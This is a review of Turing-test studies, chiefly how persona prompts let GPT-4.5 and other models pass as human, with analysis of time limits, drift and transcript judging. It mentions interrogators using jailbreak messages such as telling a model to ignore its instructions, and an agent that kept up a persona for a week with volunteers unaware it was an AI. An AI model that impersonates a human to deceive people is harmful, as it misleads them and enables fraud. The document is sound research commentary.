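GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games and GPT-5 won 59% of its fifteen-minute games, but this drop doesn't isolate the effect of the extra ten minutes because the model changed too. Only Llama and ELIZA played at both lengths. Since no undergraduates played the longer version, the fifteen-minute results should be compared with the five-minute games on Prolific. Llama's win rate fell from 65% in those games to 56% at fifteen minutes, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. The five-minute limit therefore inflated both win rates by roughly ten percentage points relative to fifteen minutes.

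Either fall alone could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for each runs from a rise of about two points to a fall of more than twenty. The similar size of the two falls makes an effect of test length more likely. But the two experiments used different people at different times, and participants in the later one may have been more familiar with chatbots.

In the five-minute games, interrogators who spent longer with Llama were more accurate, while those who spent longer with ELIZA were less accurate. Interrogators could stop whenever they liked, so the ELIZA result may only mean that those who immediately recognized it as a machine ended the game early. When everyone had to stay for fifteen minutes, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

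So extra time probably helps interrogators somewhat, but ten more minutes didn't help them enough to pick out the human reliably. Jones and Bergen suggest that an hour or several hours might be enough. Tests of that length would also be more informative about fraud in which a machine keeps up a false identity for days.

### Why lack of information cannot explain 73%

If the interrogators had guessed at random after five minutes of text, GPT-4.5 would have won half its games. It won 73%, which corresponds to a d′, the measure of how well judges tell two kinds of witness apart, of about −0.87 (95% interval about −0.6 to −1.1). The value is negative because the interrogators usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human. Its magnitude is slightly larger than the 0.74 implied by Turing's forecast of 70% correct identifications.

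Jones and Bergen's explanation for this is that interrogators cannot observe humanlikeness directly, so they compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs write. A machine can seem more human than real people if it fits the interrogators' idea of human writing better than they do and avoids what interrogators expect from an AI. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 had a d′ of about +0.5, which means interrogators judged it somewhat less human than the average participant. Adding the persona instructions made it seem considerably more human than the average participant.

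The narrow channel contributed to this by giving the interrogators little to compare except wording and manner. The human witnesses were also at a disadvantage, because Jones and Bergen had tried several personas for the model and chosen one that worked, while the humans simply acted as themselves. The researchers remark that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experiment could easily test this and show how much of the 73% came from the model's ability and how much from better advice about what interrogators like.

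A 73% win rate may not count as passing, because Turing's test is usually understood as a test of indistinguishability, and a machine that interrogators pick three times out of four is plainly distinguishable. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, the more relaxed or expressive one might win most of the games, and nobody would conclude that this person had failed to imitate a human. The reply is persuasive if some people do win around 73% of their games against other people, but the study didn't test this because no two humans competed against each other.

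### What interrogators asked and what they noticed

The researchers classified the questions in every game, often placing a game in more than one category. In 61% of games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50%, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and in 13% they tested awareness of the immediate situation, such as the weather or the layout of the screen. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning like the ones Turing imagined, such as a request for a sum or a chess move.

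Much of this questioning was friendly and easy to answer. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override a model's instructions (for example, by telling it to ignore everything it was told before), or typed something bizarre, such as random letters or invented words, which the 1991 Loebner Prize rules had banned.

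The accuracy figures don't show that anyone can learn to spot a machine by typing nonsense. Few interrogators tried it, and those who did may have been more skilful in other ways. The figures also combine all the machines, including ELIZA, which was easy to identify. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies could explore whether teaching people these techniques makes them better at telling humans from machines.

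Interrogators mostly cited conversational manner to explain their verdicts. Linguistic style, such as typing errors or word choice, made up 27% of reasons, and the flow of the conversation made up 23%. Others wrote that they could "just tell". Popular AI recounts that one interrogator chose GPT-4.5 over a real person with 87% confidence, citing its "human vibes".

Interrogators were most accurate when they relied on more specific evidence, including how directly a witness addressed questions and whether it lacked knowledge. One interrogator correctly identified the human because that witness did not know something that "any AI should know". Turing expected that a machine would need to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to hide its accuracy. A language model must also pretend not to know many things that most people have never heard of.

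These habits help explain the persona's success. If people judge mainly by style, an instruction about style will greatly change their verdicts. Jones and Bergen argue that although superficial faults can make a model lose a three-party test, superficial tricks alone cannot make it win, because it must seem more human than the actual person it is compared with.

This is too generous in one respect, because a direct comparison protects against tricks only if the judge compares the right things. An interrogator who compares slang and punctuation will choose the witness who uses them more convincingly. The model still has to hold a sensible conversation, which ELIZA cannot do, and perhaps that is what the researchers mean. But GPT-4.5 could presumably do that without the persona, and it lost nearly two-thirds of the games it played without one.

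Bergen's conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* is more modest: the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Machines already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so intelligence no longer distinguishes a human witness from a machine. On this reading, a win rate of 73% is good evidence that GPT-4.5 can pass for a human stranger in a short text chat, but weak evidence of how well it reasons, which most interrogators didn't try to assess.

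### Objections to the prompt, the judges and their shared knowledge

Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, in which it worked best with GPT-4.5 and Llama. They then tested their choice on new participants, so the exploratory trials did not inflate the 73%. Reporting the exploratory result would probably have exaggerated the prompt's quality, because luck helps determine which of many combinations does best. The 73% still measures the performance of a carefully selected combination of model and prompt, not of GPT-4.5 in general.

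A stronger version of the objection is that the researchers did the difficult part by working out what seems human. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model with no prompt would lose trivially by admitting what it is. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Jones and Bergen concede, though, that the models could not easily infer the right behaviour from a bare description of the task. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear humanlike but have less "ability to figure out what it would take". A fraudster can write a persona as easily as a researcher can, so the need for one gives potential victims little protection. Who wrote the persona matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model understands people.

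*Who are you?* (2026) also calls the effect strongly prompt-dependent, and illustrates this by comparing GPT-4.5's 73% with the 49.7% that GPT-4 achieved with its best prompt in 2023. But these scores come from different models and different tests, since GPT-4.5 took a three-party test and GPT-4 a two-party one. GPT-4.5's scores with and without the persona are much better evidence that the effect depends on the prompt.

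Other critics doubt that the interrogators were trying hard. Responding to the preprint, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) object in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that participants received no bonus for a correct verdict and took no quiz on the rules. They also think that alternating between the two roles may have confused people, and that a test in which about a quarter of interrogators fail to spot ELIZA is not working properly. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the judges were strangers to the witnesses and were not recruited for their skill at catching impostors.

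Lack of effort would push win rates towards 50%, so it could help a weak machine pass, but it can't produce GPT-4.5's 73%. As a rough calculation, suppose that every attentive interrogator recognised ELIZA, so all of its wins, 23% of its games, came from people who were guessing. Guessers are right half the time, so they would account for 46% of verdicts. If the same proportion guessed in the GPT-4.5 games, they would have contributed 23 of its 73 percentage points. The other 50 points would have come from the 54% of interrogators who were paying attention, and more than nine in ten of them would have chosen GPT-4.5 as the human.

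That is an extreme assumption, and many people who chose ELIZA had a reason. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". But the calculation shows that removing careless interrogators would strengthen GPT-4.5's result. The same correction slightly lowers Llama's win rate among the undergraduates, from 45% to 43%.

A reward might also lead attentive people to ask harder questions, so this part of the objection is valid. Jones and Bergen propose future tests with incentives, expert interrogators, and practice with feedback. In their data, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, so ordinary familiarity does not seem to be enough to improve it.

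The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants against all six machines. Jones and Bergen think shared knowledge may have helped, since students could ask one another about current slang or places to eat on campus. This in effect widened the channel, because the interrogator could check answers against first-hand knowledge. The students also asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they were more accurate than the Prolific participants with nearly every kind of question, so neither explanation accounts for the whole difference.

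Whatever the source of the students' advantage, they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students 69% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) likewise started from the expectation that the Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder for a language model. In 36 games in Finland, 47% of the judges' final verdicts were correct, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. With so few games, the judges may still have had a fair amount of skill, but the result provides no evidence that a shared culture helped them identify the machine.

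### Newer models

All the language models in these experiments are now out of date. Real Python, a website for programmers, lists release dates in October and November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Published Turing tests still use older models. *Beyond pass or fail*, published in October 2026, used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5 and collected its GPT-5 judges' verdicts in September 2025.

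More capable models won't necessarily score higher. GPT-4.5 without a persona did little better than a program from the 1960s, and interrogators' ideas about how an AI writes will change as they use newer systems. A persona that avoided the habits of 2025 chatbots may itself become a familiar sign of a machine. But a newer model may be able to work out how to seem human without a persona. Researchers could test this by giving it only the basic instruction with which GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games.

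## Turing tests that loosened the limits: no clock, paired chats and longer conversations

Jones and Bergen gave their interrogators five minutes, and fifteen in a later experiment. Other researchers have used everything from two-minute chats to games with no time limit, and between 44% and 97% of judges identified the machine in these tests. Conversation length may not explain all of this variation, because some of the tests changed other conditions too. A longer conversation can expose a machine in two ways. The judge collects more *evidence*, which helps even if the machine behaves the same way throughout. The machine may also *drift*, meaning that its behaviour changes as the conversation goes on, for instance because its replies get longer or it starts agreeing with everything. Few of these tests can separate the two effects.

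### Two minutes with a stranger

The largest Turing-style test on record, and one of the shortest, was an online guessing game released in 2023 by AI21 Labs, an Israeli language model developer. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month and made over 10 million guesses.

Each player chatted for two minutes with another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. The two sides took turns, and a player had 20 seconds to write a message of at most 100 characters. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2. Each had a persona, usually with a name, a job and a home town, and many used slang or made spelling mistakes. Jannai and colleagues also gave the bots local news and weather reports, and programmed some to leave the chat if the player offended them.

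Players correctly identified humans 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time, or 68% overall. Jannai and colleagues see this as close to Turing's 70% forecast. But the overall figure depends on the share of partners that were bots, and the forecast was about three-party games. The two rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.87, with a slight bias towards answering "human". Judges with that sensitivity would pick the human in about 73% of three-party games, so the bots fell just short of the forecast.

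A year later, Jones and Bergen's interrogators had five minutes with GPT-4 and achieved a d′ of only 0.34. The two-minute players did much better, although they should have done worse if time mattered most. Some of the bots they faced probably ran on weaker models than GPT-4. Players could also return as often as they liked and saw a running count of their correct guesses, so many had practice with feedback.

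The two-minute limit was also less restrictive than it sounds. A typical chat contained four or five messages from each side, about as many as interrogators exchanged with each witness in Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games, where they split their time between two witnesses. The messages in the two-minute chats were shorter, but a chat's time limit is evidently a poor measure of how much evidence a judge gets.

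Some players pretended to be bots, which should lower d′ by making real people harder to recognise. "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in human players' messages. But partners judged people who wrote like this to be human 75% of the time, slightly more often than usual, so the imitation seldom worked. The players whom others most often mistook for bots instead reused replies that bots had given them in earlier games.

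Jannai and colleagues had enough data to compare lines of questioning. When players brought up social media trends, they recognised 80% of humans but only 55% of bots. The resulting d′ of about 0.97 is not much above the average for the whole game, so the topic mainly made players more likely to say "human". Players who asked for things that an AI usually refuses, such as advice on breaking the law, recognised 75% of humans and 65% of bots, for a d′ of about 1.05. These differences are small, and players who made such requests may have been better at the game anyway.

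### Untimed games at the University of Canterbury

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, set no time limit on conversations. Each interrogator sat alone in a room at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with two laptops, one connected to a human witness and the other to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. After chatting with both, the interrogator labelled the laptops with sticky notes reading "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN". Everyone had practised with a dummy chatbot, and nobody played more than once. The researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students from these games because Turing had said that judges should not be experts on machines.

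Interrogators correctly identified the computer in 36 of 37 games (97%). To set their pass mark, Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16. The men therefore fooled the interrogator in 57% of their games and GPT-4-Turbo in 3%, so the model failed by a wide margin and would also have failed against the more usual standard of chance.

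The games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average (median 12). Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other researchers' machines may have passed because their tests had shorter time limits. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria cite the untimed games as evidence that longer conversations help interrogators. But across both kinds of game, Temtsin and colleagues found that a game's length did not significantly predict a correct verdict (p = 0.17).

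This null result is nearly as weak as the suggestion it undermines. The computer games produced only one wrong verdict, almost too little variation to test the effect of length, so the analysis relied mainly on the games between men and women. The interrogators also chose when to stop, which could hide a real benefit of extra time, because someone who spots the machine immediately will finish early and be right, while someone who is baffled will carry on and may still be wrong. Only four games ended within five minutes, all with correct verdicts. Nobody asked the other interrogators what they thought at the five-minute mark, so we can't tell whether GPT-4-Turbo would have passed under a five-minute limit.

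The prompt is a more obvious reason for the machine's failure. It cast the model as a Canterbury student but told it to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences", ask few questions and make frequent grammatical errors. Formal prose with mistakes is an odd way for a student to chat, and almost the opposite of the slangy persona that later worked for GPT-4.5. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself. Unless the chat software added a delay, the speed of the replies could have revealed that it was a machine.

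Interrogators can often identify a weakly prompted model within five minutes. Jones and Bergen's undergraduates picked the human over GPT-4o, a related model without a persona, in 83% of their five-minute games. Accuracy at Canterbury was 14 percentage points higher, at 97%, but the supervised rooms, the practice session and the differences between the models may have contributed to that gap along with the extra time. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a small experiment by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. Ten games are limited evidence, but they also suggest that interrogators could do very well against models of that generation under a fairly short time limit.

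### Two chats, a bonus and a quiz

Rahimov and colleagues gave the same model a simple test and a richer one. They recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In the simple test, a judge chatted with one partner for two minutes and received 50 cents regardless of the verdict. In the richer test, a judge chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine in side-by-side windows. The judge and the human witness each earned an extra 50 cents if the judge was right, and both had to pass a short quiz on the instructions before starting. The researchers ran each test with and without a persona prompt that asked the model for typing errors, hesitation, slang and personal anecdotes.

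| Prompt | Simple test, correct | Richer test, correct | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) | 25 points (8 to 42) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) | 27 points (5 to 49) |

The paper checks these differences with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the kind of test made no difference. It reports values of 4.97 without the persona and 6.21 with it, but its counts give 6.21 (p = 0.013) without the persona and 5.24 (p = 0.022) with it. The 6.21 therefore belongs to the comparison without the persona, and 4.97 matches neither, even after the usual correction for small samples, which gives 4.82 and 4.20. Both differences are still significant at the 5% level, so the main conclusion that judges in the richer test were more often right still holds.

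The reason for the improvement is much less clear, because format, length, payment and screening all changed together. The format alone could explain much of the improvement. Every partner in the simple test was a machine, so participants were correct whenever they answered "machine", and d′ can't be calculated for that test without human witnesses.

We can make a rough estimate if we assume that these participants would have judged real people to be human 73% of the time, as the players of "Human or Not?" did. Their d′ against the machine with the persona would then have been 0.46, which corresponds to 63% correct in a side-by-side test. Pairing the chats would therefore have raised accuracy from 44% to 63% even if the judges were no better at telling people from machines, leaving 8 of the 27 points to be explained by the longer chat, the bonus and the quiz. Without the persona, the same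 calculation gives 78%, leaving 15 of the 25 points. The 73% figure could easily be wrong for these participants, and with 30 or 40 judges in each group, chance could easily account for the remaining 8 and 15 points.

Rahimov and colleagues conclude that AI struggles to keep up the illusion of humanity over time when the test is more rigorous and prolonged, but their data don't support the part about time. Other models have passed five-minute tests, and the design can't separate the effect of the last three minutes from that of the second chat window. The study also used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The Llama model in Jones and Bergen's tests has 405 billion. A small model is reasonable for comparing two tests, because a model that always passed or always failed would show no difference between them. But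 the results are weak evidence of how a stronger model would do in the longer, paired test.

The bonus may have worked partly by getting people to exchange more messages. Conversations in the richer test contained about 14 messages, compared with a median of 8 in Jones and Bergen's games, which lasted just as long.

### A machine that drifts

Conversations of a hundred exchanges are tedious for volunteers, so Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, had the machine write most of the conversation. They gave a language model 100 turns of a real person's chat history (a turn is one side's message or messages and the reply) and told it to answer in that person's style. A second person then discussed the same topic with the model and, separately, with the person it was imitating. The 236 judges, all volunteers, read the two conversations side by side and picked the one with the machine. The pass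 rate is the share of verdicts that were wrong, so 50% means that judges were guessing.

In the longest condition, the model first wrote both sides of ten conversations, each ten turns long. The researchers added each conversation to the model's prompt before it wrote the next. The second person then chatted with the model for another ten turns, and the judges saw only those last ten turns.

| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns (judges read the last 10) |
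|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

Between 3 and 10 turns, the judges had more to read and the model had more time to drift, so either could have lowered the pass rate. Between 10 and 110 turns, the judges read the same amount, so the fall in GPT-4's pass rate from 38.9% to 13.3% can't be due to their gathering more evidence. The model's last ten replies had become less like the person's.

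In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Qwen responded to an early remark about escape rooms by saying it was a scaredy cat too. After 100 turns of its own writing, it answered the same remark with two enthusiastic sentences about the thrill of solving mysteries. When the two sides exchanged single messages, Qwen's were on average 4 words longer than the real person's in the ten-turn test and 14 words longer in the 110-turn test. It also overused emojis. GPT-4's messages stayed short, but in the conversations it invented, it took less initiative and mostly just agreed.

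The drift may be larger here than in a real conversation, where a human partner would have kept supplying human messages for the model to adapt to. By the end, half of the chat in the model's prompt was its own imitation, which nobody had checked for quality, so any bad habit could reinforce itself. On the other hand, the judges never saw the first 100 turns, so they could not notice if the machine later contradicted those turns. The 13.3%, which rests on only 25 topics, therefore measures drift under severe conditions and does not estimate how often GPT-4 would pass as human through 110 turns of questioning.

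Drift also depends on the software around the model. The agent in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) worked from summaries of each day's chat and sustained its persona through a week of messages with 22 volunteers. The volunteers did not know that one of their two chat partners was an AI. Developers can reduce drift, but it is harder for them to counter a patient judge who keeps asking questions.

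### Varying the length and little else

The experiment in *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to changing only the amount of evidence, though it used written discussions instead of live chats. Participants saw a Reddit post with two comment threads, one real and one written by Llama 3 or GPT-4o. The two threads always had the same structure and the same length, ranging from a single comment to 16.

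The researchers had predicted that longer threads would be easier to judge. Of 1,205 verdicts from 203 participants, 61% were correct, and length made no significant difference (p = 0.36). Accuracy was highest at eight comments and close to chance at 16, where readers may have lost concentration. Only the eight-comment threads differed significantly from single comments, and with several lengths compared, one significant result could be due to chance. More text therefore does not necessarily help people judge, at least when they can read a thread but cannot follow up on a suspicious answer.

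Evidence from live games agrees, but is less reliable. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, sorted 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games by length and found that human accuracy stayed near chance at most lengths. They caution that the longer conversations may have involved different machines or harder cases. *Human or Machine?* (2026) likewise found no significant effect of length in spoken dialogues.

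Judges can also improve without longer conversations. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had teams of middle-school students chat in 100-second rounds with bots that impersonated them, then vote on who was a bot. The students became more accurate with repeated play, even though the researchers had given the bots more personal information by then. They came to rely less on wording and more on what they knew about one another. Unlike Jones and Bergen's interrogators, they found out at the end of each game who had been a bot. If an experiment gave the same judges short games first and long ones later, researchers could easily mistake this kind of learning for an effect of conversation length.

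These results don't rule out that more time helps interrogators. The best evidence that it does, though weak, is that Llama and ELIZA both scored about ten points lower in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games than in their five-minute games.

A better experiment would randomly assign the length of each game, perhaps 2, 5, 15 or 45 minutes, and keep the model, prompt, format, pay and instructions the same. Each judge would play once, and nobody could stop early. There may be little reason to go beyond 45 minutes. About nine in ten of Temtsin and colleagues' games involving a computer ended within 23 minutes, and interrogators in a pilot for *Who are you?* had 20 minutes to tell someone they knew from an impostor but consistently decided within ten. However, people who stopped early might have learned more if they had continued.

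The experimenters could separate drift from evidence by giving some judges five minutes with a fresh witness and others five minutes with a witness who has already talked to somebody else for forty minutes. If the second group identified the machine more often, the cause would be drift, as in Wu and colleagues' test but with a real person on the other side. A third group could accumulate evidence without drift by having several five-minute chats with the same witness, with the machine reset each time. These judges would have to avoid referring to earlier chats, because the reset machine would have no record of them. The human witnesses would need to follow the same schedules, because people also become terse and bored after forty minutes of typing.

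Such an experiment would need about 370 games at each length, ten times as many as Temtsin and colleagues played against the computer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the machine's win rate from 65% to 55%. Researchers could use fewer games by asking every judge for a provisional verdict at two, five and fifteen minutes of the same conversation, although judges who give a verdict after two minutes may be reluctant to change it.

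## Judging from transcripts and single outputs

Some of the tests described so far used judges who only read a conversation, but they did not measure how much a judge loses by not asking the questions. To measure this, researchers have to show new judges the same conversations that interrogators held live, and the result will depend on how well the interrogators chose their questions.

### What interrogators did with their freedom

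In Jones and Bergen's 2023 two-party test, 1,979 people completed 6,845 games. The researchers discarded 2,104 games in which the interrogator had just met three machines in a row, because players reported that they had come to expect another. In the 4,730 games analyzed, interrogators judged GPT-4 human about half the time when it used the best prompt. They judged it human only 35% of the time when it used a version of that prompt that asked for fewer spelling mistakes, though that version was used in just 57 games.

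Jones and Bergen recruited 500 paid participants for their 2024 test. With an adapted version of the same prompt, interrogators judged GPT-3.5 human 50% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4. 36% of interrogators made small talk, and only 13% tested knowledge or reasoning. Those who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78% of the time, though they may have been better interrogators regardless of what they asked. A reader of one of these transcripts is therefore much more likely to find small talk than a hard question.

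### The same conversations with new judges

In a *displaced test*, new judges read transcripts of earlier Turing tests and give their own verdicts. In an *inverted test*, a language model judges the transcripts. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) compares the results of two studies that used both methods.

In the first study, from 2024, the interrogators were right 64.8% of the time. People who read transcripts scored about 16 percentage points lower, slightly below chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, acting as judges, also did worse than the interrogators. The human readers and both models judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they judged real people to be.

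The readers and the interrogators came from different populations, so the readers may simply have been worse at the task. This weakens what looks like strong evidence that judges need to ask their own questions. Rathi and colleagues therefore repeated the study with a single population. In total, 111 undergraduates played 616 two-party games of up to five minutes, 395 of them with machines. Another 50 participants each read 50 transcripts, giving 2,500 verdicts, or about four per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o also read the transcripts.

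| Judge | Correct about people | Correct about machines | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% | 0.81 |
| Human readers | 73% | 53% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o as reader | 92% | 25% | 49% | 0.73 |

(The d′ values, which measure sensitivity, follow from the two columns of correct verdicts.)

The gap between interrogators and human readers shrank to four points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The test statistic implies a 95% interval from roughly 5 points in the readers' favour to 13 in the interrogators' favour. Asking one's own questions could therefore still give a moderate benefit, but probably not one as large as the 16 points in the first study.

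The choice of transcripts can also create a gap, because readers who see mostly conversations in which the interrogator was fooled will probably be fooled as well. Even an unintended change in the mix of witnesses matters. The readers in the second study were right about the most convincing machine only 16% of the time, so if every machine transcript had come from that witness, their overall accuracy would have been about 37% instead of 60%. But each reader in this study received a random sample of all the games, so selection is unlikely to explain the remaining four points.

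### What a reader misses

When a transcript reader finds an answer suspicious, the interrogator may have moved on to another subject, or ended the game early because the answers so far were convincing. Transcripts also omit how long each reply took. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people may think harder about a conversation they are taking part in.

Given all these disadvantages, it is surprising that the readers did nearly as well as the interrogators. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the interrogators may not have known which questions would expose a machine, or that current models may be good enough to answer such questions without being detected. The small talk in the 2024 games supports the first explanation. If the interrogator asks how the witness's day was and never follows up on the answer, a reader misses very little. Readers might even judge better from a skilled interrogator's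 transcript than by asking their own questions, though these studies used only ordinary participants.

Shared background may also matter. Readers from the same population as the interrogators gave the same verdict as the interrogator 68% of the time, compared with 55% in the first study. Rathi and colleagues suggest that similar people have similar ideas about how machines behave, and so would have asked similar questions. But the readers agreed with one another more than with the interrogators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 among readers and 0.43 between readers and interrogators. Taking part evidently gave people a somewhat different impression of the witness, but it did not make them much more accurate.

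Personas swayed the readers as much as they have swayed interrogators. The readers judged GPT-4o human 30% of the time when its prompt merely told it to persuade the interrogator, 64% when it played a sarcastic character, and 84% when it played the informal bad speller from the 2023 test. They judged real people human 73% of the time. These rates imply that in a side-by-side comparison with a real person, the bad speller would be judged the human about 61% of the time. The readers correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they were not accepting everything as human. They did not improve over their 50 transcripts, perhaps because nobody told them which verdicts were right.

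### GPT-4o's leniency

GPT-4o was about as sensitive as the human readers to the difference between humans and machines, with a d′ of 0.73 compared with their 0.69. This does not support Rathi and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from GPT-4o's 49% accuracy, that it is less sensitive than people. GPT-4o scored badly because it said "human" for 81% of the transcripts, when nearly two-thirds of them came from machines. A judge with the same sensitivity and no bias towards either answer would have been right about 64% of the time.

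The comparison slightly understates how well people did, because pooling 50 readers with different thresholds makes their d′ smaller than a typical reader's. It also combines all the witnesses, including ELIZA, which GPT-4o identified as a machine 84% of the time. However, GPT-4o judged the best machine, the informal persona, to be human in 95% of transcripts, compared with 92% for real people. A stricter threshold would therefore make GPT-4o much better at identifying weak machines, but would not help it tell the informal persona from a person.

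### Single answers in language and vision

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) reports 72,191 tests in which a judge saw one item, such as a caption or a conversation, and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Many of the judges therefore had far less to go on than a transcript with several replies. The items came from 636 people and 37 AI systems and covered six tasks. There were 1,916 human judges. The 2025 version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for each task. The accuracy figures below are the average of a judge's accuracy on human answers and on machine answers.

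| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged human | Human judges' accuracy | Trained classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 54% | 57% | 78% |
| Associating a word | 58% | 53% | 53% | Much higher than people's |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 57% | 66% |
| Naming the main colour | 55% | 39% | 58% | Lower than people's |
| Naming three objects | 53% | 37% | 58% | 81% |
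| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

The machines came close to passing each of the six tests, but as a group they did not fully pass any, because human judges' accuracy stayed a little above 50%. These averages combine strong and weak systems. Judges recognised captions by BLIP, an image-captioning model, as machine-written only 37% of the time. When GPT-4o did all six tasks, judges' accuracy ranged from 44% to 56%, at or near the 50% expected from guessing.

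A score near 50% can mean that the machine is a good imitator or that people cannot read the evidence. The eye-movement task is an example of the second. When Zhang and colleagues laid a set of eye movements over the wrong image, judges spotted the mismatch no more often than chance. People have little idea what normal eye movements look like, so fooling them is weak evidence that a machine imitates those movements well.

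The trained classifiers, simple programs that learned from labelled examples to separate human answers from machine ones, give further evidence that people overlook information. In captioning, the classifier reached 78% accuracy without access to the image, while people reached 57%. The captions contained signs of their origin that people missed, so a short answer can fool people even when it is long enough to identify.

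The classifiers had a large advantage because they trained on thousands of answers, while most human judges received no feedback. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate trial in which people did get feedback, and trained a classifier on only as many examples as those people had seen. People did better than this classifier on captions and about as well on conversations, but still did worse on word association, object naming and eye movements. Classifiers also did worse against AI systems they had not trained on. In the conversation task, this put them slightly behind people, though they judged single sentences while people read the whole exchange.

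The captioning task may also have made the human writers seem less human. Their instructions required at least six words and banned proper names, guesses about what someone in the picture might say, and openings such as "There is". The interface was modelled on one used to collect a standard set of captions, and several of the AI systems had been trained on those captions. People therefore had to write in the style the systems had learned, which removed much of what might have identified them as human.

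Longer texts also leave readers uncertain. *A moral Turing test*, from Google DeepMind, asked people to identify the source of written justifications for moral and other choices. Their accuracy was above chance but below 75%. Their guesses depended partly on length, typing errors, first-person pronouns and words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save".

### From reading to asking

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test, in which judgments were far more accurate than those based on their transcripts. A judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time, for 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, and then said which was which. Every verdict was correct, even in a variation where the people tried to imitate a machine.

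Judges succeeded even with only one exchange, so the ability to follow up a suspicious answer cannot explain this result. Several other things had changed. Judges could choose the subject, while the transcripts covered set topics such as films and sport. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question and announced that it was an AI. Its replies also differed from people's in length and timing, despite the researchers' efforts to match them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, judges no longer achieved perfect accuracy (28 judges, 188 trials), although they did better with more exchanges.

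Having a person to compare with the machine probably helped readers too, even though they couldn't ask questions. They recognised the machine 56% of the time when it was talking to a person, but only 43% when two machines were talking to each other. (These are the paper's figures, although one of its sentences states the reverse.)

### Chatbots that ask the questions

In October, Agarwal (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, an article for the technology site Digital Trends, that seven chatbots had identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. The description matches a preprint, *When machines judge humanness*, which gives the same three identifications but a total of 238 tests. The two totals are consistent if each of the seven chatbots questioned all seven models under both of the study's prompts, which makes 98 tests, and the other 140 involved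 people. This breakdown is inferred from the study's design, but if it is correct, the chatbots identified the AI in about 3% of those 98 tests.

The judges included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models. Unlike GPT-4o in the inverted test, they could ask each hidden participant up to ten questions, and they asked about seven on average. They still gave AI participants a higher average probability of being human (0.88) than they gave people (0.78). Leniency would explain why both numbers were high, but not why the number for AI participants was higher. The judges, like many human interrogators, misjudged what a person sounds like.

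The judges' questions were most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and about half the reasons they gave for their verdicts were about an authentic personality or genuine emotions. A language model can answer such questions easily, while a person may well be briefer and less forthcoming when a stranger asks about their feelings.

Labelled examples may help chatbot judges more than the chance to ask questions. In Zhang and colleagues' conversation task, ChatGPT judged transcripts poorly without examples. After seeing one conversation with the speakers correctly labelled, it recognised 59% of the people and 56% of the machines, close to the human judges' accuracy.

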